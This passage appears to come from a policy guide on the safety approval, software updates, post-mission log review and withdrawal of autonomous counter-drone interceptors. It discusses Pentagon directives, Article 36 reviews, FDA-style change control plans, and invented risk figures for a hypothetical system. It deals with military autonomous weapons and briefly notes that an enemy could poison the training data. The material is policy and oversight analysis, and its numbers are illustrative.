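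If another service or federal agency has already cleared a component, configuration, use case, test result or safety measure, officials must also use its documents to speed up their own decision. According to the announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, once a system has passed a weapons safety review, no service may review it again in the same configuration and use case unless a material change has introduced a new danger. A material change is one large enough to make earlier evidence unreliable. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for these reviews.

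When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while others complete the longer-term paperwork. This memorandum also sets the 10-day target for legal reviews and requires components to share completed reviews. Hegseth also wants faster access to radio frequencies and a single process for authorising tested systems to operate on military networks, so that authorisation takes days or weeks instead of months.

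A buyer can cite parts of the memorandum to justify caution. The Pentagon will not count a purchase as a success unless operators can use the system lawfully and safely, including having the right training. The memorandum also leaves existing rules on operational use in place and does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

The corrected copy of 5 November mainly changed the route for legal reviews. Components now send completed reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel for the unmanned-systems office, according to Vincent. Hegseth also removed a line that had the deputy helping to coordinate "a fielding review". He may have removed only the deputy's role, or he may have left the review without a coordinator. The Pentagon had not explained the change when Vincent reported it. She described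 no change to the rules on reusing approvals or issuing interim ones. The senior review of autonomous weapons has its own directive, so a buyer should not assume that the deletion affects it.

### When the faster rules suit a learned system

It is sound to treat delay as a risk if the official estimates both the harm from waiting and the harm from deploying. Suppose nine interceptors would prevent one death every 400 days on average, and 40 would prevent one every 200 days. A 90-day delay would then mean 0.23 more expected deaths than deploying nine drones, or 0.45 more than deploying 40, before counting accidents. In that time, nine drones with the cut-off would fly 810 sorties and cause at most about 0.07 serious accidents. Forty without it would fly 3,600 and could cause up to 4.9. If each accident killed one person, these figures would favour the conditional approval over waiting. They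 would not support full approval, although the true harm might be far below its upper limit.

An interim approval can therefore suit a learned system when someone has measured the risk within narrow limits and a separate barrier guards against the rest. The danger is that the Pentagon's announcement gives no number for "low or manageable risk". Someone could describe 2,000 sorties without a failure as low risk, even though they do not rule out 14 times the permitted harm.

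The deadlines also affect when the buyer should test. If 40 drones fly once a day, 2,000 sorties take 50 days, so a buyer who starts testing only after the request will miss the 30-day limit. Lawyers should specify in advance what information they need, such as error rates for each type of object, because their 10 days begin only when they have it.

Evidence reused at a new site is more likely to mislead when a system relies on a learned recogniser, because the recogniser's mistakes depend on its surroundings. A warhead that is safe to store at one base is usually safe to store at another, so repeating that review wastes time. But suppose the interceptors have flown 27,300 clean sorties at a desert base, and a second base with the same drones and task is next to a hospital. A medical helicopter appears in one engagement in 500 there, and the recogniser labels half of these helicopters hostile.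 The interceptors would start a dangerous action once in 1,000 sorties, nine times the permitted rate, even though the system, its configuration and its stated use case were the same.

Moving autonomous software to a different type of vehicle can also cause problems. Army Times' *BAE teams with Forterra to build autonomous armored vehicle* (2025) reported that Forterra's driving software was already in service on several types of vehicle. When BAE Systems began putting it into a tracked armoured carrier, the engineers had to account for a difference in how the vehicles turn. A wheeled vehicle slows down for a turn, but a heavy tracked one needs power to pivot, and "autonomous software didn't realize that", a BAE vice president said in Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026). The fault may have been in ordinary programmed code, and the engineers found it during development,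 when it is cheap to fix.

The US Army found similar limits when soldiers tested unarmed supply vehicles from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* quotes officials saying that a system that struggles in the jungle might still be useful in Europe, and that commands elsewhere could buy through the same agreements. The companies also had about 45 days to improve their vehicles before the next assessment. A buyer in Europe could use the same agreements, but the November results would come from different terrain and older versions of the vehicles.

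Before relying on an earlier approval, an official should check that the weights have the same fingerprint, then compare the surroundings, group size and number of drones per operator with those the approval covered. A fault found at another base should be taken seriously even if conditions differ, because it shows what the system can do, but a clean record is much less informative. The task force's store of hazard assessments could therefore be more useful for warning officials about faults than for letting them skip tests.

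The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026) began in April and is examining how far the services follow the task force's guidance on testing and buying these systems.

### Project Agincourt

The Pentagon is also redesigning how it buys autonomous systems. In June 2026 Hegseth created a single office, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, to direct most of this work. The office's responsibilities include smaller drones, counter-drone systems and swarming software, so it would probably handle the interceptors. On 30 September he launched Project Agincourt, in which the office's leaders are to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to The National Law Review, they are also to test a purchasing process that connects operators, developers and manufacturers.

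Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, wrote in a letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They also promised that nobody would declare systems ready "on paper", and told industry that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

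A competition between companies could improve the evidence on operators, because the people who will use the system take part from the start, but it provides weaker evidence on rare failures. Suppose one company's interceptor destroys 92 per cent of its targets and starts a dangerous action once in 500 engagements, while a rival's destroys 88 per cent and does so once in 10,000. In a competition of 100 engagements, the first would probably score higher, and it would have an 82 per cent chance of showing no dangerous action. Organisers should therefore add planted faults and friendly aircraft to the exercise, and set a safety threshold that a company must meet before its hits count towards its score.

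The new office also combines roles that a cautious buyer would keep apart. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), it makes the main buying decisions, sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and judges when a system is ready for mass production. It can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. A single office with all the information may act faster on a bad result than several offices that each have part of it. But this office's leaders have to deliver quickly, and they would be judging the safety of their own programmes. Some outside checks exist. The Pentagon's general counsel supervises the office's lawyers, and the deputy defense secretary chairs an executive board that advises it.

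A lot of money is at stake. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. The group now comes under the new office.

The command is still a proposal. The president can create it under existing law, but Congress may have to grant the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already has, as Vincent reported in December. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests but less power to buy. Until this is settled, a buyer should ask in writing which office will accept the risk and which will check the tests.

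### Whether control before launch is enough

The conditional approval relies mainly on decisions people make before the interceptors take off. Whether those decisions can justify using a weapon that nobody effectively monitors is a moral question as well as a technical one.

Those who think an official can sometimes justify approving a system that operators cannot fully monitor can point to older weapons. A gunner cannot recall a shell, and people judge him by what he knew and what precautions he took when he fired. If that standard is enough for a shell in flight for 30 seconds, it is hard to see why it could never be enough for an interceptor that flies for as long inside closed airspace. An operator who stops only nine in 100 failures also adds little moral protection, and may make the official less careful about everything else.

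The most serious objection is that the gunner chose the target, whereas the commander who activates the interceptors chooses only a place and a kind of target, and the network selects the object. If it attacks a rescue helicopter because of the way evening light falls on the rotor, no person will have judged that helicopter a valid target. Testing can show how often such mistakes happen, but a low error rate doesn't replace a person's judgement about the particular target. Afterwards, the commander can say that the attack was unforeseeable, the operator that there was no time to intervene, and the supplier that it had disclosed the weakness. All three may be right, which would leave nobody answerable for the deaths.

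Defenders can reply that a person's judgement can cover an attack without identifying the specific target, if the limits ensure that the judgement holds for everything the weapon can reach. If the commander knows that no crewed aircraft will enter the closed airspace for 20 minutes, the judgement that anything flying there may be attacked covers every object inside, including those the network picks for bad reasons. The cut-off keeps the attacks inside that airspace, whatever the network has learned. The official who signed the approval is also answerable, because they knowingly accepted a stated risk of harm that nobody could predict in detail.

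The reply seems right for the interceptors, but its strength depends on how empty the area is. In a town, drawing a boundary cannot make everyone inside it a lawful target, so telling lawful targets from other people would again depend on the learned recogniser. Some critics also hold that a person must decide on each killing, however low the system's failure rate, though their argument applies less directly to weapons aimed at drones.

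Even over closed airspace, the justification holds only while the commander's information is correct. A lost light aircraft could cross the boundary in the twelfth minute, so somebody still has to watch the airspace, which is much easier than watching 40 interceptors. An air traffic controller who sees the aircraft five kilometres out, flying at 60 metres per second, has 83 seconds to halt the group.

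## Controlling updates and withdrawing approval after fielding

Thirty days into the 90-day approval, the supplier offers new software for the interceptors. Attackers have begun covering their drones with netting, which often makes the recogniser miss them, so the supplier has retrained it on pictures of netted drones. (The netting and all figures for the interceptors are invented.) The signed approval covers only the software version whose fingerprint is attached to it, so the unit cannot install the new version until someone approves it. This restriction is sensible because the 2,000 clean sorties were flown with a different network. The new one may recognise netted drones well but may also mistake a parachute for one.

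The approval also covers only a particular use. Suppose the commander does not change the software but raises the number of interceptors in the air from nine to 12. The operator can attend to only nine of them, so the share of failures the operator stops, m, falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The upper limit on harm rises from 0.9 to 1.05 in 10,000 sorties, which is above the risk tolerance, T.

### What counts as a material change

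A change is material if it could make earlier evidence unreliable. To decide this, the buyer can check whether the change could alter any figure or finding in the approval record. The amount of new code is a poor guide. Lowering the interceptors' confidence threshold for attacking from 95 to 80 per cent changes one number, but it could greatly increase the number of mistaken attacks. The buyer's testers should classify each change, since the supplier gains from a lenient classification. If nobody can establish what a change affects, the testers should treat it as material.

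| Change | Notice only | Partial retest | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software outside flight, targeting and the console | A new battery report for mechanics | – | – |
| Retraining or new data | – | Same kinds of target, with tests agreed in advance | New scoring rule or network design |
| Sensors | Identical replacement part | New camera of the same type | Thermal camera added |
| Targets | – | New model of small attack drone | Crewed aircraft, vehicles or people |
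| Terrain | – | Similar base with similar air traffic | Base next to a hospital or civilian airport |
| Vehicles per operator | Fewer than approved | More, up to the largest group tested | More than anyone has tested together |

Notice still requires a dated entry and a new fingerprint for the changed file. A partial retest repeats the tests whose results the change could affect. If the change increases the number of vehicles per operator, the partial retest repeats the planted-fault trial. A full review repeats testing, legal review and risk acceptance.

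For the netting update, testers could replay the camera recordings from the 2,000 sorties through the new recogniser. If it never labelled a protected object hostile, the recordings would be almost as strong evidence for it as they were for the old one, provided the supplier had not trained on them. The buyer should therefore withhold some recordings from the supplier. Replay is of little use for testing a new manoeuvre policy, because a drone that turned differently would have recorded different pictures, so testers would have to fly the drone with the new policy.

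Lawyers make a similar distinction. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) argues that an existing weapon becomes "new", and needs another review under Article 36, only after a material change. Altering software that defends a state's own networks so that it pursues the enemy on the enemy's networks would be a material change, but making a drone smaller to save fuel would not. British guidance, which Buchan cites, appears stricter because it calls for further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The definition of a material change also determines whether testers can re-examine counter-drone weapons, since Hegseth's memorandum bars a repeated safety review unless a material change has introduced a new danger.

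### Ukraine and the cost of slow approval

In Ukraine, each side quickly responds to the other's innovations with its own. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, warned that current American legal reviews could not keep up with this cycle. In their example, taken from a 2025 symposium, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and a weapon's sensors stop recognising them. Armed forces may then need to update the software within hours rather than weeks or months.

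Delays in re-approval make the interceptors less effective. Suppose attackers change their drones' disguise every 30 days. The interceptors destroy 90 per cent of drones in a familiar disguise and 40 per cent in a new one, and retraining takes three days. If re-approval takes another 21 days, the software is up to date for only six days in 30, and the interceptors destroy 50 per cent of the drones on average. If re-approval takes three days, they destroy 80 per cent.

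Under US Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and a central legal office has to review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough call this office a single point of failure. They suggest letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews, delegating some reviews to regional commands, or creating a central board to fast-track urgent cases. They also want the Army to decide when retraining a reviewed weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

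Delegating the decision to units closer to the front does not give them the expertise to make it. A unit's lawyer could see that the retrained interceptors still attack only drones, but could not judge the recogniser's error rates without testers. Buchan doubted that commanders and their legal advisers would always have the technical knowledge, or access to experts, to review AI in the field. In the most promising version of the proposal, the central office reviews the basic weapon and a regional command reviews its modifications. The central office could then specify in advance which tests each modification must pass.

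### Learning during use

A supplier's update is a single file. Testers can examine it before anyone installs it, every drone gets the same version, and the unit can go back to the old one. Software that learns during use keeps adjusting its own weights after delivery, so the fingerprint would no longer match after the first flight. If the 40 interceptors learned separately, they would end up running 40 different, untested versions.

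*Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2023) explains why weapons that learn during use are difficult to review legally. Article 36 requires review before a weapon enters use, so reviewers would have to foresee everything it might encounter and learn, which is probably impossible unless the learning is tightly constrained. Many lawyers and officials therefore favour repeated reviews in the field. But these could defeat Article 36's purpose of preventing the use of unlawful weapons, because a weapon might already have used a learned behaviour in combat before reviewers examined it.

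According to the paper, each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review. Repeated reviews are lawful only if reviewers can be sufficiently sure that the weapon's behaviour will stay within what they reviewed. This usually requires limits on its learning, which must be tighter when the legal risk is greater.

For example, suppose reviewers have assessed attacks by the interceptors up to a height of 300 metres. If the interceptors currently attack up to 150 metres, and learning can raise this by at most five metres a day, the next review is due within 30 days. The five-metre limit is the weak point, because a small change in a network's weights can cause a large change in behaviour, even when learning is slow. A programmed ceiling of 300 metres, enforced by the independent cut-off, would be a much better basis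 for the schedule.

The paper also separates learning that needs a new review from learning that does not. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target is pursuing the same goal more efficiently, and needs no new review if the risk of unlawful behaviour stays the same. If it learned to attack closer to civilians than the original review assumed, it would need a new review even if it hit more targets. The distinction can be hard to apply. For example, an interceptor that learns to approach from below has improved its aim, but when it misses, it now continues towards whatever is above.

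Reviewers may also be unable to reach the weapons during combat, and each weapon may have learned something different. Software that reports its own changes could help reviewers decide which weapons to examine first.

Later work disagrees about how much continuing review the law requires. Buchan, responding to Australia's official guide and other scholars, rejected continuous review throughout a weapon's life, arguing that only a material change makes the weapon new. Like the 2023 paper, he would let some changes go ahead without a new legal review. But people may not discover a change in learned behaviour until they test for it, whereas they can see that a drone has become smaller. Even on Buchan's view, the buyer would have to keep monitoring a learning weapon to know when it needs a new legal review.

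In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) recommended reassessing military AI repeatedly, both in formal reviews and during operations. He presented this as best practice, not as a binding legal duty. He was concerned that armed forces may dismiss an AI failure as an unavoidable accident and miss the chance to prevent the next one.

The interceptors do not need to learn in flight. The buyer can have the supplier switch learning off, collect recordings and retrain the network in a laboratory, which keeps the same version in every interceptor but slows adaptation. Learning during use is easier to justify for a jammer that has to respond to unfamiliar signals within minutes, particularly if a fixed filter blocks the protected frequencies.

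### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has a way to avoid a new application for every update to a medical device that uses AI. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can authorise a range of future changes along with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

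- a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the method for each change, covering data, retraining, tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and installation
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA recommends including only a limited number, each specific enough to test. If an update fails its test and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, it must record the failure and leave the update out. A significant change outside the plan, or one made by a different method, will probably need a new application. Manufacturers should use the FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance.

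One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict emergencies. The manufacturer cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan included no tests of prediction.

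The FDA also expects tests to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. If interceptor updates were compared only with the previous version, and each was allowed to lower the recognition rate for medical helicopters by one percentage point, ten updates could all pass and together lower it by ten points.

A plan for the interceptors could allow the supplier to retrain the recogniser on new small attack drones. The sensors, manoeuvre policy, cut-off, and limits on height and speed would stay the same. Testers would use recordings the supplier had never seen, and the unit would keep the old version ready to reinstall. The netting update would fit this plan, but an update that let the interceptors attack the crews launching the drones would not.

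The method is harder to transfer to military systems where it depends on predicting changes. A medical device manufacturer can usually describe next year's patients, but an enemy chooses disguises that nobody predicted. The plan can allow for this by approving a type of target instead of a list of known drone models. The enemy also influences the training data. If it made its drones look like medical helicopters and the supplier retrained on those recordings, the interceptors could learn to attack real medical helicopters. Every update, whatever its purpose, therefore needs to be tested on protected objects.

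Time is a bigger obstacle. A fast update leaves time for perhaps 300 test sorties, which 40 drones could fly in about eight days. Even if no failures occurred, these sorties would show only that the failure rate, r, is below one in 100. To keep harm within T with nine drones in the air, the cut-off would then have to stop 98.3 per cent of the failures that the operator missed, compared with 89 per cent under the existing approval. Testers could demonstrate this with about 180 planted failures if the cut-off stopped them all. They could do most of this work once, before the plan began, and check a smaller sample after each update. A stronger barrier would therefore allow faster updates. But the new version might fail in a way the cut-off cannot stop, for instance by attacking a friendly drone inside the permitted airspace, so the sample has to include any new kinds of failure.

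The medical regulator is also separate from the manufacturer and can take legal action, including seizing devices, if the manufacturer departs from its plan. In a weapons programme, the office that wants an update may also be the one that checks it. The approving official should therefore sign the plan and name someone outside the programme to confirm that each update complies with it.

### Reviewing logs after missions

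If the operator cannot watch every interceptor in flight, reviewers can examine what it did afterwards. This comes too late to prevent a first accident but may prevent a repeat. Kwik described a hypothetical drone that kills several civilians because a pattern in their traditional clothing confuses its software when seen from a particular angle. Careful testing has missed the fault, and several platoons have similar incidents within a month. A prompt report from the first platoon could have protected civilians near the others.

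For each sortie, the interceptors' logs should contain:

- the fingerprint of the software, the time and the drone's position
- the sensor recordings, the label and confidence given to each object, and the commands to the flight controls
- what the console displayed, what the operator did and when each order arrived
- the state of the radio link and any action by the cut-off
- an independent record of what the object was, such as radar tracks, air traffic records or wreckage

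Without the last item, reviewers would know only what the recogniser concluded. It would record "hostile drone" whether it was right or wrong.

An interceptor that hits its target usually destroys its own recorder, so the most important sorties could leave the least data. The drone should send essential data to the ground during the flight, although jamming may interrupt this. If a sortie's log is missing, reviewers should count the sortie as unreviewed rather than assume it had no problems.

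The buyer should own the logs, store them on its own computers and be able to read them without the supplier's software. Otherwise it might have to ask the supplier for evidence of the supplier's own mistake. The supplier needs copies to correct faults, but should not receive the recordings reserved for testing later versions.

If r rises unnoticed to one in 1,000 sorties, then by the rule of three a review of 3,000 sorties has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. If reviewers recognise only half the failures they see, the chance of finding one falls to 78 per cent, and they would need to review 6,000 sorties to bring it back to 95. The buyer can measure the share they recognise by mixing records of known failures in with the ordinary ones. Even if reviewers recognise every failure, the method is slow, because nine interceptors each flying once a day would take 333 days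 to complete 3,000 sorties.

Near misses give an earlier warning because they happen more often. Suppose the interceptors normally pass within 50 metres of a friendly drone on 1 per cent of sorties, or three times in 300. Reviewers could investigate if this happened seven or more times in 300 sorties. They would then have about a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rate had not changed, and about an 80 per cent chance of catching a tripled rate. Nine interceptors would fly 300 sorties in just over a month.

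If there are too many logs to review them all, a random sample alone is not enough, because a tenth of the 3,000 sorties would have only a 26 per cent chance of including a failure. Reviewers should examine every attack, every intervention by the operator or the cut-off, every lost link and every unfamiliar object, then add a random sample to catch failures that show none of these signs. Software can sort the logs first, but it should not depend on the recogniser it is checking.

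The operator should report an incident directly to the buyer's safety office as well as to the commander, because the commander may be reluctant to lose the interceptors. The office then warns every unit using the same version and sends the logs to the supplier. The supplier, which is required by contract to report faults, passes on warnings from other customers. Each report needs to include the software fingerprint, or nobody can tell whether an update made the problem better or worse.

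### Restriction, suspension and withdrawal

The official should set triggers for stopping the interceptors before they enter service, because after an incident everyone involved will have reasons to call it an exception. For the interceptors, the triggers could be:

| Action | Trigger | Who can order it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Seven close passes in 300 sorties, or missing logs from more than one sortie in 20 | The commander | Testers explain the cause and the official agrees to lift the limit |
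| Suspension of every drone with that version | One dangerous action, even if someone stopped it; one failure of the cut-off; an unapproved fingerprint | The operator halts the local group; the safety office extends the halt to every base | The official signs again on new evidence |
| Withdrawal | The supplier cannot correct the fault, the limit on harm stays above T, or the supplier concealed a failure | The approving official | A new application and a full review |

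The figures justify suspending every drone after one harmless incident. Suppose the nine interceptors complete the 90 days and one of them starts a dangerous action, which the cut-off stops. With one failure in 2,810 sorties, the upper limit on r is 1.69 in 1,000 and the upper limit on harm is 1.01 in 10,000. That is just above T, so the figures no longer support the approval. Drones at the other bases have to be suspended too, because every copy of the network has the same fault.

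A suspension leaves the base exposed, and an enemy that worked out the triggers might try to set them off before a raid. The commander therefore needs a fallback that does not depend on the suspended software, such as guns or jammers. The unit could also reinstall an earlier version, as the FDA asks device manufacturers to consider. In the example, the older network has a record of 2,000 clean sorties but often misses netted drones, so reinstalling it would give the commander a less effective defence whose risks are known.

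To withdraw approval, the buyer has to remove the software from every drone, including spares in storage. It also has to find out who else relied on the approval, since another base may be flying the interceptors based on the same record. The official should keep a list of every unit that received the record and tell them all of the withdrawal on the same day.
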